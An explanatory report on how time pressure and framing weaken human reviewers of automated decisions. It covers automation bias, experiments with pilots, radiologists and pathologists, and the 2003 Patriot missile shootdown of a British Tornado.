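# Human oversight of automated decisions under time pressure: when the check protects and when it is symbolic

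## What a human check is for, and how haste and framing weaken it

Engineers and lawmakers use the term human oversight when a person can examine, change or stop what an automated system proposes or does. Suppose software that watches a factory's cameras reports a fire, and a guard has ten seconds to confirm the report before the sprinklers flood the floor. How often will the guard stop a false alarm? The reviewer is the person who has to accept or reject the system's output, such as a guard, pilot, radiologist or police officer. An alert is a message from the system that something needs action, such as a fire, a weapon, an intruder or a match in a database.

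Many automated systems count as safe or lawful because they have a human reviewer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public sector algorithms, and concluded that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the results mixed and point to studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. The two readings probably differ less than they seem to, because a reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has and how much the system has settled beforehand.

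Time pressure here means having less time to decide than a sound check of the evidence takes, so it depends on the task. Three seconds may be plenty to press a stop button, but ten minutes may be too little to review a difficult scan.

### What the reviewer is there to do

People who add a human reviewer to a process often don't say what the reviewer's job is. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize regulators for this in *Humans in the Loop*, and list nine roles a human might fill, including slowing a process down and preserving someone's employment. Four jobs matter most for checks made in a hurry: catching errors, adding context, carrying responsibility and reassuring the public.

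Most people think of a human check as a way to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MIDAS flag people for welfare fraud, charge them and begin to take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found 93% of the program's findings wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer took part. The gap suggests that the reviewers caught some errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still too high an error rate for fraud accusations.

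Adding context is a different skill. A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may be based on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That is sensible for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The program works as designed in this case, but its estimate doesn't account for the refusal, which the physician knows about.

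A reviewer can bear responsibility without preventing any errors. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was in such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then paid to install a modified version of the same system on other destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such set-ups are often outside the human's control, and that the law should stop scapegoating the people in them. Green argues that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift blame to the lowest-ranking operator.

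A human check also provides reassurance, because a named human makes an automated process easier to accept. Green thinks this reassurance does the main harm, because the reviewer's presence gives a false sense of security and agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to defend on the merits.

Oversight is symbolic when a person formally decides but almost never changes a wrong outcome. It can still assign responsibility and reassure the public, which partly explains why nobody removes it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test that judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

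### Automation bias, anchoring and ordinary trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on an output that is wrong, as when a guard confirms a fire after an alert triggered by steam. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when smoke drifts across the screen but the guard does nothing because no alert appears. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

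*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which the reviewer never consults the available evidence, from a strong form, in which the reviewer sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The weak form looks like negligence. In the strong form, the reviewer treats the system as a higher authority than the evidence or their own judgement.

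Either form of automation bias requires contrary evidence that the reviewer could practically check. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if something contradicts it, such as instruments that visibly disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that occur because the workload is unreasonable or because checking would take far too much effort. So a guard given ten seconds and one blurred picture could approve false alerts all year without showing automation bias, and the fault would lie with whoever chose the time limit and the picture.

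Anchoring is the influence of the first figure or answer a person sees on their later judgement. It often occurs alongside automation bias and gets confused with it. A judge who sees a high score for the risk of reoffending becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues describe the mechanism as selective attention, meaning that people notice the details that fit the anchor. Anchoring can occur without a machine or any particular trust in the source. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of a system is therefore a poor remedy, because the figure has already influenced their judgement by the time they start being sceptical.

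Researchers call trust calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its actual performance warrants. Someone who accepts a good system's output nearly every time may be well calibrated, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove bias. People can also rely on a system too little. After seeing an algorithm err, they sometimes reject its advice even where it outperforms them. An override, meaning a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output, can improve a decision only if the output was wrong.

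### What the system settles before the reviewer looks

Framing covers everything the system settles before the reviewer looks: the label, the evidence shown, the options offered and the default outcome. A text message from a bank can contain all four. Suppose a customer on a train reads that her bank suspects fraud on a £312 payment to HLM Retail Ltd, that she should reply YES to block her card or NO to allow the payment, and that the bank will block the card in five minutes if she does not answer.

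The bank's message labels the £312 payment "fraud", so the customer starts from the bank's conclusion. If the bank had asked whether she spent £312 this afternoon, she would have started from her own memory. The message shows only the amount and a company name. She did buy a coat for £312, but the shop had a quite different name over the door. The bank also knows that the buyer typed in the correct PIN, which would have settled the matter, but it left this out of the message. She can block or allow the payment, but she can't hold it until she gets home and finds the receipt. If she doesn't reply, the bank blocks her card.

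A bank could defend each of these choices, and none involves deception. But they all push in one direction, and research on professional reviewers suggests that such pushes matter. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review which found that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with and without a meaningful choice oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a choice felt that they knew less about the situation, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with one.

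Defaults can weaken a human check even without time pressure. If an employer demands a written justification for every override and none for agreement, the system's output becomes the default, and reviewers must defend any other view. Doctors in the United States who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a decision-support system, risk being seen as overprescribers and possibly losing their licence. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but still preferred to use them, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. People in that position defer knowingly, so training them to resist automation bias would not address their reason for deferring.

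### Four conditions, and what removes them

Sterz and colleagues list four things a reviewer needs to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the organisation ignores by default. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. A reviewer whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders lacks this ability. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

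These conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are exactly what makes a person morally responsible. On this account, a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent a harm is not responsible for it, even if their employer gave them the role so that they would carry the responsibility.

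Haste first weakens epistemic access, because a few seconds are rarely enough to find out whether a warning is correct. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the chance to override ends before the person can reach the button. It need not remove self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worker who sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as effective oversight. The reflex is enough because the danger is in plain view and one obvious action ends it. The guard with the fire alert is worse off, because the guard has no time to check whether the alert is correct.

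The parts of framing fit under the headings in their scheme, though framing is not a heading itself. The label and the choice of evidence reduce epistemic access, and missing options reduce causal power. A default that takes paperwork to override affects intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who know they must file a report after an override may let an output stand because they expect to have no good explanation for rejecting it. Haste and framing both reduce epistemic access, and each makes the other's effect worse. A reviewer who has ten seconds instead of an hour can't look for what the screen left out and has to rely on what it shows.

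Part of this problem is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating most of a job in process plants and cockpits makes the remainder harder. Designers replace operators because they consider them unreliable, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include emergencies. Manual skill fades without use, so the person who takes over in a crisis may by then be a beginner. Operators of manual plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly cannot do this and acts on minimum information. Having operators watch the process continuously does not solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log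 does not help either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible because a company installs the computer to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it has decided well.

### How many errors get through

A little arithmetic shows how quickly a check can empty out. Say the factory's software raises 1,000 alerts in a year, of which 10 are fires and 990 are steam, welding sparks or low sun on a wall. Let q be the chance that the guard accepts an alert without an independent look, that is, without forming a judgement from evidence other than the system's conclusion. Let s be the share of false alerts that such a look would catch. The share of false alerts stopped is then

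(1 − q) × s.

If the guard always looks (q = 0) and catches nine in ten false alerts by looking (s = 0.9), the check stops 891 of the 990 false alerts and 99 get through. If the guard instead accepts four alerts in five without looking (q = 0.8), the share stopped falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and about 812 false alerts get through. The guard is still just as accurate when looking, and the log records a human confirmation for each of the 812.

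| Chance of accepting without a look (q) | False alerts let through if s = 0.9 | False alerts let through if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 396 |
| 0.4 | 455 | 634 |
| 0.8 | 812 | 871 |
| 1 | 990 | 990 |

The table includes a column for s = 0.6 because 0.9 is optimistic when the reviewer and the system see the same image. Studying the picture is still an independent check, since the picture is evidence other than the system's conclusion, but it is a weak one. The false alerts are the pictures that looked enough like a fire to mislead the software, and many will mislead a person for the same reason. Steam at dusk, for example, looks like smoke. If half of the 990 false alerts are of that sort, and the guard catches three in ten of them and nine in ten of the rest, s is 0.6. The label then lowers s further through anchoring, because the guard looks for flames and finds something orange.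 A temperature reading or a phone call to the floor goes wrong for different reasons than the camera does, so it can catch errors that the guard would miss by looking at the picture again.

Haste raises q, because reviewers may have no time to look, and lowers s, because a hurried look catches less. The formula treats q and s as fixed and separate, which they are not for real reviewers. Presumably people are most likely to skip the look when an alert seems convincing, but convincing false alerts are the ones that most need checking.

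Looking can also do harm. Let c be the chance that an independent look cancels a true alert. With c = 0.1, the guard who always looks prevents 891 needless floods a year and dismisses one real fire. That does more harm than good if a missed fire is worse than 891 needless floods, and in an occupied building it might be. The factor (1 − q) multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so a guard who looks less often does proportionally less of each, and the comparison stays the same. Alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts after many that needed no action, can lead the guard to cancel alerts without looking. The formula does not cover this case, in which the guard prevents every needless flood but also dismisses every real fire.

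### Whether deferring to a better system is a mistake

Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that 990 of the 1,000 alerts are real and 10 are false, and the guard is as good as before. A guard who always looks now stops 9 false alerts but cancels 99 real ones, while a guard who never looks lets through all 10 false alerts and cancels no real ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the guard should agree with the system every time, and calling this a bias seems unfair. This objection gets stronger as the system improves.

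Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify in a reasonable time, or at all. Human intervention, they add, might even be undesirable in such cases. They object to the strong form of automation bias, where the reviewer has contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. A sceptic can reply that such reviewers may lack confidence in their own judgement, and that an unsure person does well to side with whichever has the better track record.

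Their first answer is that whether trust is calibrated depends on how well reliance matches the system's real performance, not on how confident the reviewer feels. Their second answer is an example in which a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, but the scoring system returns "high risk". The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people who live from gig work, but defers to it because it has usually been right. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, we can fairly call it biased.

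The example is persuasive because the officer knows something about this kind of case that makes the overall record a poor guide. A system whose alerts are right 99 times in 100 overall may be right only 60 times in 100 for irregular incomes. In 100 such cases, a reviewer with s = 0.9 and c = 0.1 would stop 36 wrong outputs and cancel 6 right ones, so checking is worthwhile again. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) reaches a compatible position from the theory of knowledge, arguing that an AI's output should count as one reason among the total evidence, sometimes a weighty one, and should not replace the reviewer's judgement.

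The reply is weaker when the reviewer has no such specific knowledge. Jovchevski and colleagues judge calibration by outcomes, but in the pathology experiment they rely on, experts who replaced their own estimate with the AI's did worse in 38 cases and better in 29. With a split that close, the outcome of a single case is little evidence of whether deferring was sensible.

They also make a moral argument that does not depend on accuracy. Someone who follows the system against the evidence can defend the decision only by pointing to the system's general record, not to anything about the person it affects. In matters of life and death, they argue, the human is there to weigh the particular case. They hold that an error made through this kind of deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system with explicit authority to decide. That seems too strong, since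 the people affected have an interest in fewer errors, whoever makes them. But the argument does show that a reviewer who agrees by habit is no longer weighing the particular case.

All of this assumes that the reviewer has contrary evidence and time to weigh it. When the reviewer has only seconds to decide and sees only the evidence for the system's recommendation, agreeing may well be the rational choice, but then the review catches no errors. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, rather than reliance on the operator. If no one can provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

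## Experiments with wrong advice and short deadlines

When a guard confirms a false fire alert within ten seconds, the label may have misled the guard, the time may have been too short, or both. Investigators of a real incident can seldom separate these causes because they occur together. Experimenters can separate them by giving people wrong advice without a deadline, then adding the deadline and seeing what changes. They find fairly consistently that many people follow wrong advice, including experts who could have recognized the error, but their results on deadlines conflict.

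### A false fire in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots in a simulated glass cockpit, where computer screens replace most of the dials. At one point the system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, and these did not support the message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

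Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots later described how they had decided, they were prone to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer who followed a false alert may sincerely describe evidence that was not there, so the reviewer's own account gives accident investigators weak proof that a check took place.

Shutting down an engine on a false fire warning can be reasonable for a pilot in doubt, because an airliner can usually land with one engine off, while a fire left alone may destroy it. Skitka's group later ran scenario studies partly to test whether such errors come from a general preference for action rather than deference to the computer. Caution could explain the shutdowns in the simulator, but it doesn't explain the false memories.

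The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This comparison was made in a later analysis and was not randomized, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable.

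### Students who knew the gauges were right

An experiment with 80 students rules out caution as an excuse for following wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the matching button. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that all the other instruments were always accurate.

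The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six of them it gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without one. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, while 23% of the group followed all six.

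Students with and without the aid had only ten seconds to press the button before a gauge returned to normal. The unaided students missed almost nothing, so the aid rather than the short deadline must have caused most of the omission errors.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They considered it fairly unreliable, yet followed it over gauges that they knew to be perfect. The argument that it can be rational to defer to a better system therefore can't justify any of these errors, because the gauges were more reliable than the aid.

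The students might still have been justified in not looking at the gauges, because each glance took attention from the joystick task, which demanded it constantly, and the aid was nearly always right. The total scores support this. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, because they gained more on the 88 events where the aid worked than they lost on the 12 where it failed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) summarise what appears to be the same experiment by saying that the people without the aid performed better. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but the NASA report's totals show the opposite. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm the 12 failures would have done, and the higher total score means little if they represent emergencies.

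Some students may never have looked at the gauges, which is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Others may have seen the contrary reading and discounted it, which is the strong form. Later work on automated aids suggests that people may also look at the contradicting instrument without taking in what it shows. This third kind of error is hard to detect from records, because a log can show that a reviewer opened the evidence but not whether they took it in.

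### Wrong suggestions for radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test on doctors, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

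| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that monitored only those cases could not tell how differently the groups would handle wrong ones. Experience more than doubled a reader's chance of choosing the right category despite a wrong suggestion, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more often than the right one in those cases.

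These figures compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, not to images read without any suggestion, so the fall in accuracy reflects both the loss of correct help and the harm done by wrong advice. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category also counts as incorrect, so the inexperienced readers may have copied the suggestion in fewer than 80% of their ratings. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

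A missing alert can mislead doctors as well. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This matches what the students did when the monitoring aid gave no alert.

It is less clear how much of this has to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. Much of what people call automation bias may be how uncertain people ordinarily take advice. An automated adviser differs from a human one mainly in its reach, since a faulty system can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

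Doctors can still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the workload fell by 44%. The experiments on wrong advice concern the minority of cases in which the system fails, which are the cases a human check is meant to catch.

### Puzzles against the clock

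The pilots, students and radiologists all faced wrong prompts, but none of those studies compared their behavior with more and less time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a puzzle about sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to pick the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The screen showed everything they needed to check the AI's recommendation, given enough time. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior but workable one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

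For the participants under time pressure, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. It turned orange near the end and red at zero, but they could keep working past zero. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer.

In one experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When the advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). But the comparison was poor because people who had worked against the clock kept up the same pace after it disappeared. If the same happens at work, reviewers who learn the job during a rush may keep rushing their checks in quiet hours.

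The researchers therefore ran the experiment again with 316 people, each working for 20 minutes either with clocks throughout or with none. This time the clock made a clear difference when the advice came first. Overreliance, the share of flawed recommendations that people accepted, rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and the average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. Among people who had to answer before seeing the advice, overreliance rose from 0.36 to 0.44, which the researchers describe as a marginal increase.

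Participants under time pressure accepted more flawed advice, but their results suffered only slightly. When the advice came first, time pressure lowered average accuracy from 0.77 to 0.74, on a scale that gave half a point for an inferior medicine. Without AI, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Hurried participants were therefore much better off with a fallible AI than without one. Half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that would still have worked, and someone short of time may sensibly settle for one of those.

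The averages don't show how widely participants differed. Those who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, with or without a time limit, and the researchers could not reliably predict from personality questionnaires who would overrely. A manager who knows only the average therefore can't tell whether every reviewer skips some checks or a few reviewers skip nearly all of them.

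### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, tested deadlines on experts doing a task from their own work. The 28 participants, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did so again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, and its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

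An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also wrong. This happened equally often with and without a countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate the effect of wrong advice. It is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the 25% line without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore have had nothing to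 do with the advice.

When experts gave up a correct judgement, their average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin, because there were only 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it, and the errors varied widely in both groups. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a standard error of about 6 points for a difference of 8, so the difference could well be due to chance.

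### How far advice moves an estimate

Counting reversals misses smaller shifts. An expert who moves from 40% to 60% because of an AI's figure stays on the same side of the line, but the figure has still influenced the estimate. Researchers often measure this influence, which is a form of anchoring, with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 80%, and the pathologist settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, which means the pathologist moved halfway towards the advice. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The value is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they went past it. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the value is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

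Rosbach and colleagues define this measure but report a normalised version, which always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The two agree when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Outside that range they differ, as the table shows for an initial estimate of 40 and advice of 80.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
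|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the pathologist has moved away from the AI's figure, but the normalised version still shows some reliance on it, because any change of mind raises the score, whatever the cause.

The experts averaged 0.48 on the normalised measure without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. A separate regression estimated how much weight experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's in their final answer. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the expert's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48, so hurried experts weighted the two almost equally.

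Rosbach and colleagues read both results as stronger anchoring under time pressure, but noise could explain at least part of them. Experts who worked without AI had an average error of 13.6 points at their own pace and 15.3 with the countdown. Less precise estimates differ more from one round to the next, and the normalised measure counts those differences as reliance. The regression has a related weakness because the expert and the AI look at the same tissue, so the expert's second estimate would partly match the AI's figure even if the expert never saw that figure. If time pressure makes the first estimate a poorer guide to what the expert sees in the image, the regression will attribute more of the second estimate to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that such regressions are hard to interpret when both sides have the same information.

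Even if the extra reliance is real, it may be good judgement, because people who know their own estimate was hasty ought to give it less weight. With the AI's help, the experts' average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, lower than the 13.6 points when they worked alone with no countdown.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same 28 experts to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Experts who had made a mistake when working alone relied more on the AI when its figure was close to their wrong one. Under the countdown, this link weakened, but overall reliance on the AI rose. Hurried experts may have followed the AI with less regard for whether it agreed with them.

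### When hurry helps

Time pressure can improve decisions. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) describes an experiment in which people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time followed the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

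Time pressure can improve performance with a good aid because people with plenty of time often overrule it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes earlier work in which unhurried people ignored a highly reliable aid so often that they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. In the 2013 experiment, this benefit was greater for targets that were hard to find than for easy ones.

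The same reviewing habits can help or hurt depending on how often the aid is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose an unhurried operator catches four in five of the aid's errors but overrules about one in nine of its correct answers. A hurried operator catches only one error in five but overrules about one correct answer in fifty. If the aid is right on 95 of 100 images, the unhurried operator overrules 11 correct answers, corrects 4 errors and ends with 88 right. The hurried operator overrules 2, corrects 1 and ends with 94. If the aid is right on only 60 images, the unhurried operator ends with 85 right and the hurried one with about 67. An organisation that tests its reviewers only while the system is working well will conclude that haste does no harm.

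Other experiments found no benefit from shorter deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one of them, a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), as evidence that people can rely less on a system when time is critical. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag, and worked either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before they inspected the image, the shorter time harmed performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time harmed only those who worked alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

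These main results are about how well people performed, so they are only indirect evidence of how much people relied on the aid. But the drone experiment suggested that a deadline might stop people from ignoring good advice, and these results are evidence against that.

### Why the results differ

The results probably conflict partly because the deadlines fall at different points in the decision. Swaroop and colleagues discuss work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, while cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. A plausible explanation is that changing one's mind takes time, so people under a deadline tend to keep the answer they already have. That answer is likely to be the system's if its conclusion was on the screen from the start, and their own if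 they committed to one first. This fits the large rise in overreliance among the puzzle solvers who saw the advice first, but fits less well with the slight rise that also seemed to occur among those who answered first. Asking for an answer before showing the advice is also a possible remedy for overreliance.

The deadlines also differed in how much checking they prevented. People who solved the alien puzzles alone and without a time limit took 86 seconds on average, so a 60-second limit cut into the time needed for a sound check. But pathologists normally estimate tumour cells with a brief look, and a ten-second limit made them only slightly less accurate. They were hardly under time pressure as this report defines it, which may be why the countdown did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. The 2013 drone experiment is consistent with this, since a person who can spot an easy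 target at a glance has little need of the aid, however short the time.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Swaroop and colleagues measured how often people accepted flawed advice, while Rosbach and colleagues measured how often people abandoned a correct judgement because of it and how far estimates moved. The luggage experiment measured how well people did overall. A deadline can make people follow a system more without changing their overall accuracy, because the gains when the system is right can offset the losses when it is wrong.

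### From the laboratory to an emergency

The alien puzzles are the furthest from real emergencies. The participants were members of the public, wrong answers harmed nobody, and the time pressure was mild because people could continue after the clock reached zero. The pathology experiment used experts and a routine task, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each image. The engine-fire experiment comes closest, with trained pilots, a cockpit setting and a false alarm to handle in flight. It is also the only one in which nearly everyone followed the incorrect prompt.

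The percentages from most of these experiments are hard to apply to real workplaces because the error rates were so high. The aid failed on 12% of events for the students, and between 30% and 40% of the advice was flawed for the radiologists and puzzle solvers. People who see frequent errors have reason to stay suspicious. Reviewers of a system in daily use that fails once in a thousand cases have less reason, so they may follow its rare errors even more readily. However, real danger could make people check more carefully, and pilots rehearse emergencies, unlike students in a laboratory. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these influences, so the 20% or 46% of correct ratings in the mammogram experiment should not be used to predict results in any particular workplace.

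The comparisons probably carry over to emergencies better than the percentages. Students with an aid missed far more events than students without one under otherwise equal conditions, and the eye-tracking study found the same pattern among professional readers. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than experienced ones, and pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI. It would be surprising if either pattern reversed in an emergency.

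Whether time pressure makes people defer more to automated advice is much less certain, but a very short deadline can make a human check impossible even if they don't. A pilot with one second to act can't read five indicators, however sceptical they are of the warning. Most of these experiments gave people more time, between about five seconds and a minute, which is enough for at least a partial check.

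## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and machine-selected military targets

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the crew of a US Army missile battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to shoot at an object their computer had labelled an incoming missile. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing its pilot and navigator. The crew were trained soldiers, and they had about as much time as the longest deadline in the experiments allowed.

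### A Tornado labelled as a missile

The battery operated the Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. The official British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board exchanged information with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

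The Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq while the Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was flying straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. The board found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

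The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft's flight path matched the computer's criteria as it began its descent. Those criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Patriot crew lacked several means of identifying the aircraft. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, although ground staff had tested it successfully before the flight. The battery could read encrypted IFF replies but did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.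 They also could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

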